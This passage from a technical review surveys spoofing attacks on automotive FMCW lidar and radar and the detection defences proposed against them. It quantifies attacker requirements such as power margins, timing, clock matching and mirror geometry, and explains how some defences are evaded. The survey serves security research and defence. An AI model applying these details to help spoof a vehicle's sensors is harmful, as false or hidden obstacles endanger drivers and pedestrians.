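The attacker has to match the lidar's frequency and sweep rate, but can observe them only briefly, when the beam points the right way. In the simulation, locking onto the sweep takes 1.4 microseconds. The researchers allow the attacker only 1 microsecond, the time light takes to travel 150 m and back, because the lidar can filter out any signal that seems to come from farther away. The attacker therefore stores the settings from one frame and uses them in a later one.

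Laser power does not limit a spoofer. The group calculated that an echo from a surface 60 m away loses 90.5 decibels on the round trip, while a narrow beam aimed at the lidar loses only 20.5. With equally powerful lasers, the false signal could be 70 decibels (ten million times) stronger than the echo.

The simulated attacker stood 60 m away and tried to appear at 90 m. The genuine echo produced a 40 MHz beat. The attack added a 60 MHz beat that was 19 decibels stronger, so the lidar reported 90 m.

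The attack is less precise than this result suggests. The group estimates the error in the false distance at 26.7 m, almost as large as the 30 m shift the attacker wanted. If the error varied from point to point, a false car would smear out, as happens when the lidar fires at random times. The simulation also covers only distance. In a real FMCW lidar, any error in the attacker's frequency would appear as motion, at about 0.8 m/s per megahertz. A false object would fail the comparison that Hu and colleagues propose if its measured speed did not match the rate at which its distance changed.

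### Frequency encryption

As a defence, Rezaei and colleagues propose "frequency encryption", in which the lidar picks a new random sweep rate for each frame. The lidar keeps the sweep duration fixed and changes how far the frequency moves, so the attacker's stored sweep rate is out of date.

In the simulation, the sweep rate changed by 20% between frames. For a 10 GHz sweep, the frequencies of the two signals drift apart by 2 GHz in 100 microseconds. The false signal no longer produces a steady beat, so its energy spreads over many frequencies and the false peak disappears.

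That energy still acts as noise. The simulated signal-to-noise ratio was 31.4 decibels without an attack and about 10 decibels lower under attack, even when the sweep rate varied by 60%. Rezaei and colleagues calculate that the lidar could recover its precision by widening the sweep 3.2 times, for example from 10 GHz to 32 GHz, if the laser can sweep that far.

They also kept the attacker's power low to avoid saturating the receiver. The false signal was 19 decibels stronger than the echo, but by their figures it could be 70 decibels stronger. At full power, the scattered energy might well mask the echo. Frequency encryption could then prevent a false object from appearing but still leave the lidar unable to detect real objects in that direction.

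The random sweep rates must also be unpredictable. The group suggests generating them with a physically unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, and Rezaei and Hussein (2023) outline a circuit for this based on memory cells. Each lidar then has its own code, so an attacker can't learn it by buying the same model. But if the code produces a repeating sequence of sweep rates, an attacker could record that sequence from the lidar itself.

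### Random light and relays

Recent work on FMCW lidars deals more with accidental interference than with deliberate attacks. In *Mutual Interference in FMCW Lidar Systems*, Esen (2025) built a simulator to find out when these lidars disturb each other. *Coherent Optical Modems for Full-Wavefield Lidar* (2024) describes them as sensitive to other frequency-modulated lidars and favours randomly modulated light, which is unlikely to resemble an interfering signal.

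*Mid-infrared laser chaos lidar* (2025) uses irregular pulse trains that arise naturally in some lasers, and credits their randomness for strong immunity to interference and jamming. A chaos lidar from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan reached 100 m in 2018. But random patterns make motion harder to handle. The receiver finds the delay by comparing the returning pattern with the one it sent, and Piggott notes that Doppler shifts of 50 to 100 MHz, which car lidars can encounter, severely disrupt this comparison.

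A relay that returns the lidar's own light would get past all of these patterns, as it does with coded pulses. The relayed light also has the right Doppler shift, because it is shifted once on its way to the relay and again on its way back. A fixed relay therefore produces the same shift, 2v/λ, as a fixed object in the same direction. The false object appears to approach at the car's speed, so the speed calculated from its changing distance agrees with the speed calculated from the Doppler shift.

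Figures from Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a purely optical relay could override the genuine echo, although they dismiss such relays as returning too little light. If the light loses 20.5 decibels each way between the lidar and the relay, it loses 41 in total, compared with 90.5 for an ordinary echo. Before losses inside the relay, the false signal would be almost 100,000 times as strong as the genuine one.

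## Direction, shadows and movement in lidar data

A relay can return light with the right strength, shape, code and Doppler shift, but the light still comes from the relay's position. The false object must also fit the rest of the scene. A real car hides the road behind it and was somewhere nearby a moment earlier. Most tests of this kind use the finished point cloud, so a carmaker can add them in software without access to the raw signal.

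### Where the light comes from

Unlike a radar with several antennas, a lidar does not measure angle of arrival. But its receiver accepts light only from around the direction where it is aimed, so a false point should lie close to the line between the lidar and the attacker's device.

How close false points appear to the spoofer's direction depends on the lidar's receiver. In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) calculated the smallest range of angles over which a Velodyne VLP-16 needs to receive light. An echo from 100 m away takes 667 ns to return, and in that time a lidar spinning 20 times a second turns only 0.0048°. When they fired false pulses at a VLP-16, the false points covered about 2.0°, over 400 times that minimum. Narrowing the receiving angle would make the receiver less sensitive.

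Even an angle of 2.0° would protect a car fairly well against a roadside attacker. If the device stands 3 m to the side of the car's path and the attacker wants a false object straight ahead, the device must be within 1° of straight ahead, which means at least 170 m away. But the angle also seems to depend on the attacker's light. With a weak steady laser, Shin and colleagues saw false points spread over 20°, and Cao and colleagues later affected 45° on the same lidar model. At 45°, the roadside attack would work until the car was about 7 m from the device.

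Shin and colleagues also made false points appear well away from the direction of the attacker by shining a strong, steady laser at an oblique angle onto the VLP-16's curved cover. They presume that the glass refracted or reflected the light, but they did not take the lidar apart to check. They also had no pulsed laser strong enough to test whether an attacker could place points at a chosen distance this way. If an attacker could, a car in the next lane could make a false obstacle appear directly in front of its victim. Some lidars have no curved cover and would avoid the problem.

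A direction check can therefore suggest where an attacker might be, but it cannot show that a point is genuine. If suspicious points fill one sector of the scan, the source is probably in that sector, unless the lidar's cover has bent the source's light. If the attacker stands in line with the false object, for instance on the outside of a bend that the car is approaching, the light arrives from the correct direction and the check cannot detect the attack.

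A second lidar on the same car would make this harder. Suppose it sits 1.5 m to the side of the first, with the false object 10 m and the attacker's device 40 m straight ahead of the first. The second lidar should find the object 8.5° off centre, but the attacker's light would reach it from 2.1°. If the receiving angle were 2.0°, the attacker could not put the object in the right place for both lidars. At 45° the attacker could, but would have to time pulses for each lidar separately.

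### Beams that pass through a solid car

Sixty false points were enough to make Apollo report a car a few metres ahead, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. This discrepancy prompted the next group of tests. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) suspected that detectors accept sparse cars because real cars return few points when they are distant or partly hidden.

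To test this, they took 100 partly hidden cars from the KITTI recordings and moved their points to 5 to 8 m in front of the lidar, with nothing blocking the view. Apollo, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car. In 99.5% of cases, the detector's confidence changed by less than 10%. The results were much the same for cars moved there from more than 30 m away.

A sparse car at close range with nothing in front of it is physically impossible, because its body would stop nearly all the beams that reach it. The group's defence, CARLO, looks for beams that went through. It takes each box that the detector has drawn around a supposed car and considers the wedge of space that the box covers as seen from the lidar. It then calculates

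g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the wedge).

If 2,000 beams enter the wedge and an attacker has added 60 false points, up to 1,940 beams continue to the road and buildings beyond, so g can be as high as 97%. For a real car, g should be low. The check takes about 5 ms per car, but it is unreliable in borderline cases because a slightly misplaced box lets in points from the road.

For those cases CARLO uses a slower test. It divides the box into cubes 25 cm wide, about 700 for an ordinary car, and finds which ones a beam has crossed and must therefore contain only air. In a real car, the beams stop at the near surface and don't reach most of the interior, whereas in a false one they pass through much of the box. In the group's data, the share of cubes crossed did not overlap between real and false cars. The slow test takes about 100 ms, but CARLO uses it so rarely that the average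 is 8.5 ms per car.

Without a defence, the group's attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and CARLO reduced this to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it rejected were false, though that figure depends on every test scene containing a false car. The same error rate in normal driving could mean one wrong rejection in about 210 scans, or one every 21 seconds at ten scans a second. All the wrongly rejected cars were at least 40 m away, where losing one for a single scan matters less.

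The group also built the same cue into a detector design called sequential view fusion (SVF). Its first network processes the scan as an image from the lidar's position, in which a half-hidden car appears right beside whatever is hiding it, while the points of a sparse false car are scattered among background points. This network gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, and an ordinary detector then receives the points and their probabilities. Two earlier designs also combined this view with others, but they were as easy to fool as PointPillars because the three-dimensional data dominated their results.

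SVF lowered the average attack success rate to 2.3%, but it requires retraining and makes detection slightly worse. PointPillars' score on moderately difficult cars fell from 76.9 to 74.1 with SVF but rose to 78.6 with CARLO, because CARLO also removed some false detections that no attack had caused, such as a flower bed that the detector had taken for a car.

Sun and colleagues tested both defences against attackers who knew about them, and neither defence failed. But these attackers could only shift and rotate a pattern as a whole, and they had at most 200 points, the most the group's equipment could produce reliably. The researchers concede that about 1,500 well-placed points would be indistinguishable from a car, and recommend braking in that case.

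### Missing shadows

CARLO is much less useful for pedestrians and cyclists, because even real ones return few points. The average pedestrian in KITTI has 206 points, about as many as an attacker could inject in 2020. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) therefore looked at an object's shadow, the region behind it where the lidar gets no returns because the object is in the way. They marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects. Most of the exceptions stood directly in front of something else, like a person beside a parked car.

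Their software first calculates where the shadow should be. It draws lines from the lidar past the outer corners of the object's box, as seen from above. If the lidar is at height H and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, the shadow has length

l = dh/(H − h).

With a lidar 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall casts a shadow 24 m long if its far side is 8 m away. The software scores any points inside the shadow, giving less weight to those that are probably measurement errors. If the score is too high, a classifier uses the density of the points to decide what is wrong.

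That last step is necessary because an attacker could exploit the shadow test by putting false points in the shadow of a real pedestrian, so that the car dismisses the person as a fake. Shadow-Catcher recognised abnormal shadows with over 94% accuracy, and distinguished false objects from real ones whose shadows had been tampered with with 96% accuracy. An error rate of several per cent per object would still be far too high for a system that could discard real pedestrians as fake.

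False objects can also cast shadows. A lidar that reports one return per shot loses a real point for every false one it accepts, so a dense enough false object empties the region behind it. How many points this takes depends on distance, as the group's averages for KITTI's 64-beam lidar show:

| Distance | Points on a car | Points on a pedestrian | Points on 2 × 2 m of empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
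| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,295 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 196 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 103 |

From these figures, Hau and colleagues concluded that an attacker with 200 points could imitate an object and its shadow beyond about 10 m but not closer. They therefore claim protection only up to 10 m.

A lidar set to report two returns per shot might extend that distance. A false pulse does not block the real echo, so the road would still appear behind each false point as a second return. Real cars produce double returns mainly at their edges and windows, so double returns across a whole bonnet would be suspicious.

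### Objects with no past

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher examine one scan at a time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a system, 3D-TC2, that also uses movement across scans. It gives the previous 20 scans to a network called MotionNet, which predicts the current scan as a map seen from above, with each cell labelled as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, other object or background. 3D-TC2 then lays the detector's boxes over this map and marks an object as a possible fake if the most common label inside its box differs from what the detector reported. A false car that has just appeared is marked because its box covers cells labelled as background.

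The researchers tested this on ten short drives from nuScenes, adding a false object about 8 m ahead in each of 362 scans. The table's middle columns show the share of fakes the system caught with each of two detectors. The last column shows how often the predicted labels were right without an attack, inside PointPillars' boxes up to 8 m ahead.

| Object | Fakes caught, PointPillars | Fakes caught, SECOND | Correct labels without an attack |
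|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 84.5% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 55.8% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 1.2% |

The result for cars is good, but the 95% for cyclists probably is not. MotionNet almost never predicted a bicycle where the detector reported one, so the test would seem to reject most genuine cyclists too. You et al. blame a shortage of cyclists in the training data and suggest other prediction methods. They do not give a separate false-positive rate.

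Each false object also lasted for only one scan. At 20 scans a second, the prediction covers about one second of history. A false car that stayed in place longer would build up its own history, so the test could catch it only when it first appeared. A real car emerging from behind a lorry also has no history at that point. The researchers left longer attacks for later work.

### When the attacker removes an object

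Tests that inspect reported objects cannot check an object that an attack has removed. Cao and colleagues' attack removes objects by making the lidar discard its own points. With a camera-guided device aimed at a lidar on a car driving at 5 km/h, the attack erased at least 90% of a traffic cone's points in 92.7% of cases.

CARLO made this attack slightly easier. The attacker had to clear an average of 3.34° to hide a pedestrian from PointPillars without CARLO, but only 2.7° with it, because CARLO misclassified the real pedestrian's sparse remaining points as a fake and deleted them.

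A shadow can reveal an object that the detector has overlooked. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) search for empty regions and then for the points of whatever caused them. But when Cao and colleagues erased all the points of 40 pedestrians and 40 vehicles, this method found none of them, because no points were left to connect with the shadows.

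They therefore proposed looking for shadows not cast by any detected object. Their software subtracts the shadows of all detected objects and reports an attack if more than about 15 cubic metres of empty space remains. This caught 91.2% of attacks but wrongly reported attacks in 17.5% of normal scenes, or nearly two false alarms a second at ten scans a second.

Their other proposal is simpler and worked much better. The software sorts all the points by horizontal angle and looks for a gap of more than 1°. The attack leaves a whole slice of the scan empty, which is unusual in an ordinary street because nearly every direction contains some road or wall. This test caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of KITTI scenes as attacks, or about one false alarm every eight minutes. On the group's own VLP-16 recordings, it correctly classified all 611 attacked scenes and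 all 75 normal ones.

An attacker who knew about this test could leave one point in each degree so that no gap remained. Flooding would also pass the test, because it fills the attacked directions with random points. Yoshida and colleagues note that these points are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the point cloud, although the raw signal can reveal them because their waveforms are identical across receivers.

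### Wet roads

The tests for beams and shadows rely on points from the road, and wet roads return few. A thin film of water reflects most of the light forward like a mirror, away from the lidar. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, describes measurements in which heavy rain removed over 90% of road points beyond 12 m.

A wet road defeats CARLO's quick test, because beams that pass through a false car hit the asphalt and never return. For false cars at least 10 m away, at most about 10% of the points in the wedge lay behind the box, well within the range for real cars. Shadow-Catcher also accepted false objects, because the empty road behind them looked like a shadow. Hau and Demetriou's method made the opposite error, reporting small clusters of false points as hidden objects.

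Rain also interferes with tests of movement. In simulation, the number of points on a car 13 m away varied between 50 and 100 as the rain changed. A test that tolerates such swings can miss a spoofed car whose point count varies as much, but a stricter test will flag real cars.

Capraru and colleagues also argue that rain lets an attacker succeed with fewer points, but their evidence for this is weaker. In their simulation, 20 carefully chosen points made PointPillars report a car 10 to 15 m ahead in every test, but they did so in dry weather too. The simulator cannot represent wet roads, so the simulation did not test the defences. The results on defences come from the group's other studies, one of which is still under review. Rain probably helps an attacker mainly by removing lidar points from the road behind a false object. In dry weather, the attacker would need to spoof hundreds of points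 to get the same effect.

### Comparing the lidar with inertial sensors

Many robots and some cars also use lidar to work out their position, by matching each scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* attacks this process with a false wall that moves towards and away from the lidar. The software treats the wall's movement as the lidar's own. In simulations on a university campus, this caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for a stationary wall. Indoors, with a real VLP-16, the attack succeeded nearly every time against three positioning programs, two of which already combined lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

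The defence in the same paper, ISD-SLAM, keeps the two sources apart. It calculates the vehicle's movement once from the lidar and once from the inertial sensors or wheel rotation, which a laser cannot affect. It then combines the difference in direction, E₁, and the difference in speed, E₂, into a single number,

D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂.

If D exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the lidar and uses the inertial sensors instead. After the attack, it restarts lidar positioning from the estimated current position.

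In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused. It has not been tested in the real world the way the attack was, and its developers say the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. The defence also detects only attacks that change the vehicle's estimated movement, so a single false car on an otherwise normal street would hardly affect D.

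A slow attack might also stay below the threshold. According to *D-SLAMSpoof*, a position error of 0.29 m can be enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road. An attacker who shifted the position by 3 cm a second would reach that error in ten seconds, and a speed difference that small could easily pass for sensor noise. Inertial sensors drift too, so the system cannot rely on them for long.

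### What a consistent false object costs

The general objection to these tests is that a false object with the right geometry passes them. Hau and colleagues accept this, writing that "no defense would be viable" if attackers can match the lidar's point density. The tests are still useful if matching that density is difficult enough.

In 2020, it was very difficult to inject enough false points to imitate a nearby car. Attackers were limited to 200 points, about what a real car returns at 20 to 25 m and a tenth of what it returns at 5 to 10 m. By 2023, a system called PLA-LiDAR could inject up to 4,200 points per scan, enough for a complete car at 5 to 10 m. The error rates of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 all assume the 200-point limit, so they are a poor guide to how these detectors would perform against newer equipment.

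Such an attack still takes considerable effort. Capraru and colleagues estimate that the equipment weighs at least 20 kg, and it needs an unbroken view of the lidar. In the road trials they describe, both cars drove at about 5 km/h and stayed 5 to 15 m apart. To make a false car look stationary, the attacker also has to change the delay and direction of every point as the victim approaches. Random firing times and pulse fingerprints make this much harder. On a lidar that has these defences, the false points that get through are few or scattered, so the geometric tests are more useful.

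Detectors have not since become better at rejecting false cars. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added simulated attacks to 195 drives recorded by Waymo. They built each false car from recordings of real ones, gave it 100 to 1,000 points and placed it 15 to 20 m ahead of the victim vehicle for about three seconds. The false points hide whatever is behind them, and the false car either stays in one place on the road or keeps a constant distance from the victim. Among nine detectors, those that scored better on ordinary driving tended to withstand removal attacks better but were easier to fool with false cars.

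Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the common training method of pasting recorded objects into other scenes. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2020, when their attack worked better on more fully trained versions of the same detector. The densest false cars in *ATLAS* have more points than an average KITTI car at that distance, so CARLO would probably accept them. But the simulation keeps a second return behind a false point in only 1% of cases, so it provides little evidence about lidars that report two returns per shot.

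A mirror can produce consistent geometry without any of this equipment. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors to redirect the lidar's beam, either to hide an object or to create a false one. Suppose a beam hits a mirror 10 m away, continues to a parked car 8 m from the mirror and returns by the same path. The lidar then records a car 18 m away, behind the mirror. The points have the right spacing for that distance, and they move as a real car's would when the victim drives on. The returning light also has the right pulse fingerprint because it came from the lidar itself.

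The main constraint is the size of the mirror. In this example, it would have to span at least 1.1 m across the line of sight to show the full width of a 2 m wide car. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes its method as the first software defence that removes such false points from a vehicle's lidar scan. According to *Seeing is Deceiving*, darkness and obstructions often make a camera miss objects that the lidar has correctly detected, so checking against a camera is not always decisive.

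## Power, frequency and angle of radar echoes

An FMCW radar measures the distance, speed and direction of each echo, and a convincing false signal has to match all three. Its strength also has to be plausible for its distance, since echoes weaken very steeply as distance increases.

### How strength grows as a car approaches

A radar beam spreads as it travels and is usually much wider than the car it hits. The power that reaches the car therefore falls with the square of the distance R. The part that the car reflects spreads out again on the way back, so the echo falls with the square of the distance a second time. If the radar transmits power P at wavelength λ through an antenna of gain G (how strongly it concentrates the signal in one direction), the echo has the power

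P_echo = PG²λ²σ/((4π)³R⁴).

Here σ is the radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly an object reflects. It is roughly 1 m² or less for a pedestrian and around 10 m² for a car. A transmitter at the same distance that sends power Pₛ straight to the radar through an antenna of gain Gₛ loses strength only once:

P_direct = PₛGₛGλ²/((4π)²R²).

Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times as strong but the direct signal only four times as strong. As the distance falls from 80 m to 20 m, the echo becomes 256 times as strong and the direct signal 16 times as strong.

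A radar could use this to test an approaching object. If the power rises from P₁ to P₂ as the distance falls from R₁ to R₂, the exponent is

n = log(P₂/P₁)/log(R₁/R₂),

which should be about 4 for a small reflecting object and about 2 for a direct signal.

The measured power of a car's echo fluctuates because the echo is the sum of reflections from many parts of the car's body, which reinforce or cancel each other as the angle changes, and the road adds more reflections. When the distance halves, the two laws differ by only a factor of four, so a fluctuation of that size could hide the difference. After a second halving, they differ by a factor of 16, but a car approaching at 20 m/s needs three seconds to get from 80 m to 20 m, and by then it may have to brake.

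The power test works better when the transmitter is not where the false object seems to be. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) considers an attacker who drives ahead of the victim and pretends to brake hard. The attacker's car stays 60 m ahead while the reported distance shrinks. A real car would return 256 times as much power at 15 m as at 60 m, but the power received from a transmitter with constant output would not rise.

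### Adjustable power and large flat surfaces

An attacker can imitate the fourth-power law by changing the transmitter's output. If the transmitter is at distance Rₐ and the false object is at R_f, the output has to be proportional to Rₐ²/R_f⁴. The attacker chooses R_f, and Komissarov and Wool assume that the attacker's own radar measures Rₐ. In the braking example, the output has to rise 256-fold.

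An attacker can easily match the power of a real echo, because a signal sent directly to the radar arrives much stronger. If both radars have the same power and antennas, the direct signal is 4πR²/σ times as strong as the echo, or about 4,500 times for a car 60 m away. The attacker can therefore start with a tiny fraction of the radar's power and increase it. The adjustment doesn't need to be precise, because the test must tolerate the fluctuations of real echoes.

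Some genuine objects also break the fourth-power law. A large flat sheet of metal facing the radar acts like a mirror, so its echo arrives as if from a second radar twice as far away, and the echo's strength falls only with the square of the distance. For a flat plate of width a, the fourth-power law applies only well beyond a distance of about 2a²/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Car radars work at around 77 GHz, where λ is 3.9 mm, so this distance is about 20 m for a plate 20 cm wide and over 500 m for a panel 1 m wide. The back of a lorry could therefore look like a direct transmitter in this test, at least when it faces the radar squarely, and rejecting it as false would be far more dangerous than missing a spoof.

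Komissarov and Wool suggest a different power test, which is to check for a sudden rise in echo strength within a frame, the group of chirps (individual frequency sweeps) that the radar processes together. Their attacker listens to the first few chirps to synchronise and only then transmits, so a spoofed frame would begin with a few weak echoes and continue with strong ones. They warn that weather and fading could also change the strength. An attacker who kept the timing from earlier frames could avoid the sudden rise by transmitting from the first chirp.

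### Distance and speed that agree

Early attacks on FMCW radar changed only the delay of the false signal, and therefore the measured distance to the false object. The object seemed to approach while its Doppler shift indicated no motion, so it would have failed the comparison of speeds that Hu and colleagues propose for lidar.

Komissarov and Wool showed that an attacker can satisfy it. If the phase changes by Δφ between chirps that are T_c apart, the radar calculates the speed

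v = λΔφ/(4πT_c).

The attacker's transmitter sets the delay and the phase independently, so it can give the false object any distance and a matching speed. The researchers simulated an emergency stop and a sudden acceleration, 15 times each. In the first, the victim radar measured a car braking at 10 m/s², with the gap closing from 60 m to 0 m in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, the car ahead seemed to speed away, which could lead the victim's car to accelerate into it. The measured speeds were very close to the intended ones.

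The experimental conditions were much simpler than those on a road. Two software-defined radios (radios whose signals a computer generates) exchanged signals at 1 GHz over 15 m cables, so there were no antennas and no unwanted reflections. With a bandwidth of 28 MHz, the radar could separate objects only if they were more than about 5 m apart, and the errors in the false distance were about that large. At 77 GHz, the wavelength is 77 times shorter, so the same timing error causes a phase error 77 times as large.

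The cables also carried no echo from the attacker's own car. Komissarov and Wool expect the false signal to overpower that echo, but an FMCW radar separates signals by beat frequency, so a strong false echo at 30 m does not necessarily hide a weaker real one at 60 m. The victim might therefore see the car split into two, with one staying 60 m ahead and the other moving rapidly backwards from it towards the victim.

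As with lidar, a false object that appears suddenly is suspicious. The attacker in the braking example avoids this by starting the false track at a real car's position.

### Direction

A roadside transmitter produces a false object in the wrong place unless the attacker can also change the apparent angle. For example, a transmitter 3 m to the side of the victim's path might imitate a stationary object 30 m closer to the victim. When the transmitter is 60 m ahead, its signal arrives from 2.9° off centre, so the object seems to be 30 m away and 1.5 m to the side. When the transmitter is 40 m ahead, the angle is 4.3°, and the object seems to be 10 m away and 0.75 m to the side. The supposedly stationary object therefore seems to have moved 0.75 m sideways.

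This test needs accurate angle measurements, since an error of 1° at 30 m shifts an object's measured position sideways by about 0.5 m. It also fails if the attacker is in the car directly ahead, because the spoofed signal then comes from the direction where a false car in the same lane would appear.

In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) describe a method for making one device appear as several objects at chosen angles. They sent false signals through the air to 77 GHz car radars. In their most realistic attack, the transmitter produced moving false objects even though it was not synchronised with the victim radar.

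The method exploits how the radar calculates direction from phase differences. Many radars have several transmit antennas that take turns, and they use the phase change from one turn to the next to measure direction more finely. A false signal can imitate that change, although a single transmitter cannot easily alter the phase difference between two antennas that receive the same wave.

A radar that alternates chirps between two transmit antennas could calculate an object's angle separately from the phase change between transmit antennas and from the phase differences across its receive antennas, and treat a disagreement as a sign of spoofing. If the transmit antennas are two wavelengths apart, switching between them changes the phase by 720° times sin θ for an object at angle θ. If a spoofing transmitter straight ahead adds 90° to every second chirp, the angle calculated from the switching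 is 7.2°, while four receive antennas spaced half a wavelength apart still measure 0°. The radar would have to allow for genuine signals that go out directly and return by way of a crash barrier, because those also leave and arrive at different angles.

### Errors in frequency and timing

A separate transmitter runs on its own clock, and even a small clock error looks like motion. If the attacker's clock is slow by one part in a million, the false chirps arrive 1 microsecond later every second, which the radar registers as an object moving away at 150 m/s. To keep the false speed within 1 m/s of the intended one, the attacker has to match the victim's clock to about seven parts in a billion.

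An error in the slope of the false sweep also smears the false object in range. If the radar sweeps at 30 MHz per microsecond for 50 microseconds and the false sweep is 0.1% too steep, the beat frequency drifts by 1.5 MHz during each chirp. This spreads the object over 7.5 m, although the radar can separate objects as little as 10 cm apart. A depth of 7.5 m would make a fake pedestrian obvious, but not a fake lorry.

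Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, list eight properties that a spoofer has to estimate, including the timing of the frames and the start frequency, slope and phase of each chirp. They note that most earlier demonstrations assumed the attacker knew the victim's signal. Their own method finds the signal with an ordinary radar chip, then tracks it to correct for clock errors and motion. They tested it only in simulation, but according to All About Circuits' *Duke University’s MadRadar Attack Causes Automotive Radar to ‘Hallucinate’*, researchers at Duke University have since built MadRadar, which fools car radars without prior information about them. Checking for frequency and timing errors therefore works well against a careless attacker but less well against one who tracks the victim's signal.

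A radar can make its signal harder to track by changing it at random. Komissarov and Wool suggest giving each chirp a random phase, which the radar subtracts from the echo. The phases of genuine echoes are then consistent from chirp to chirp, while false echoes have random phases and spread over all speeds. With 256 chirps in a frame, this lowers the false peak 256-fold.

Random phases may not weaken a powerful transmitter's signal enough. A direct signal 4,500 times as strong as a real echo would still be about 18 times as strong after the reduction. It would no longer look like a car with a definite speed, but it could hide real objects at the same distance. Komissarov and Wool add that random phases require more circuitry and introduce further phase errors. They also discuss changing the frequency at random, which they note other groups had evaluated only by numerical simulation.

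### Listening while the radar is silent

A sensor can also stop transmitting for a moment and treat any signal that still arrives as foreign. PyCRA, which Yasser Shoukry and colleagues presented in 2015, does this at random times. They showed that it could detect attacks on the kind of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed.

Kapoor (2017), in *A Spatio-Temporal Approach to Mitigate Automotive Radar Spoofing Attacks*, describes the calculation. The sensor measures the signal at each moment τ of a silent period of length T, subtracts the level it expects and obtains a remainder r(τ). It raises an alarm if

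(1/T) Σ r(τ)² > θ,

where θ is a threshold that allows for noise. In Kapoor's simulation of a car's adaptive cruise control, the remainder was about 20 during an attack, and the threshold was 5.

PyCRA's check depends on how fast the attacker reacts. In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) bypassed it completely on a medical device that counts drops of fluid, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. A digital sensor measures only at certain instants, so if the attacker notices the silence and stops before the next measurement, the sensor records nothing unusual.

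An attacker has a little extra time to react when a radar stops transmitting, because real echoes don't stop at once. Echoes from 150 m away keep arriving for 1 microsecond, so the radar has to wait that long before it can treat a signal as foreign. If the attacker is 30 m away, the round trip takes 0.2 microseconds, which leaves 0.8 microseconds for the attacker's device to detect the silence and stop transmitting.

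A radar could expose the attacker that Komissarov and Wool describe by leaving out one chirp at random after the attacker's device has synchronised. From then on, the device ignores the victim's chirps and transmits on a fixed schedule, so the radar would receive a false chirp even when it had sent none. In their experiment, the device listened to only two chirps, while a frame typically contains 50 to 1,000.

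### Keeping the radar from going blind

Kapoor's main objection to PyCRA is that the sensor cannot measure its surroundings while its transmitter is off, which could cause a vehicle to lose control briefly. The seriousness of this problem depends on how long the transmitter stays off. Leaving out one chirp in 256 removes 0.4% of a radar's signal, but turning the transmitter off for a whole measurement leaves the cruise control without a distance reading.

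PyCRA also cannot keep operating once it has detected an attack. Kapoor discusses a later system by Dutta and colleagues that estimates the true distance from the error measured during the silence. According to Kapoor, this system needs longer and more frequent silences, and its correction weakens if the attack continues because the algorithm starts to treat the false readings as correct.

Kapoor's alternative uses several beams that differ in direction and frequency. The radar silences them in turn while the others keep measuring the distance to the car ahead. This works because a car is wide enough for more than one beam to hit it. If a signal arrives on a silent beam, the radar discards that beam's data and calculates the distance from the rest. In Kapoor's simulations, this method was six times as accurate as the earlier methods during attacks, and more sensitive in detecting attacks.

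Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018), in *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar*, developed the approach for car radars with several transmit and receive antennas. In a cruise-control simulation, it clearly outperformed three other methods at detecting attacks and measuring distance. The simulations do not show whether it would withstand an attacker fast enough to tell which beams were active and answer only those, leaving the silent ones empty.

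### Other cars' radars

On a busy road, a radar that is not transmitting will often pick up signals from other cars' radars, which use the same band. These signals arrive directly, so they are generally much stronger than echoes. They would fail a test for foreign signals or excessive strength, and a car that treated each failure as an attack would raise constant false alarms.

Interference seldom looks like an object, however. Graff and Humphreys explain that a radar is sensitive at any instant only to a narrow band around its own sweep, and another radar's signal rarely stays in that band. Suppose the two sweeps have slopes of 30 and 20 MHz per microsecond, and the receiver accepts beat frequencies up to 20 MHz on either side of zero. The other radar's signal then stays in the band for 4 microseconds. In a 50-microsecond chirp, this produces a short burst of energy spread over many distances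 rather than the steady beat of an echo.

Two radars of the same model are more likely to produce a false object. If their chirp slopes match, the second radar's chirp has to start within 0.67 microseconds of the first's, which happens by chance about 2.7% of the time if both radars send a chirp every 50 microseconds. Even then, a clock difference of one part in a million would make the false object appear to recede or approach at 150 m/s, and it would disappear within about 1.3 seconds.

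A silent radar could use these differences to tell a spoofer from a neighbouring radar. It would have to keep generating its sweep internally and mix it with any signal it receives. A spoofer's copy of the sweep would produce a narrow, steady peak, while a neighbouring radar would usually produce a brief burst. An alarm that went off only when the narrow peak appeared in several frames would ignore most ordinary interference.

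Interference can also hide objects. As Ordean and Garcia explain, a car radar commonly decides whether a peak is an object by comparing it with the average noise at neighbouring distances. The threshold is this average multiplied by

N(p^(−1/N) − 1),

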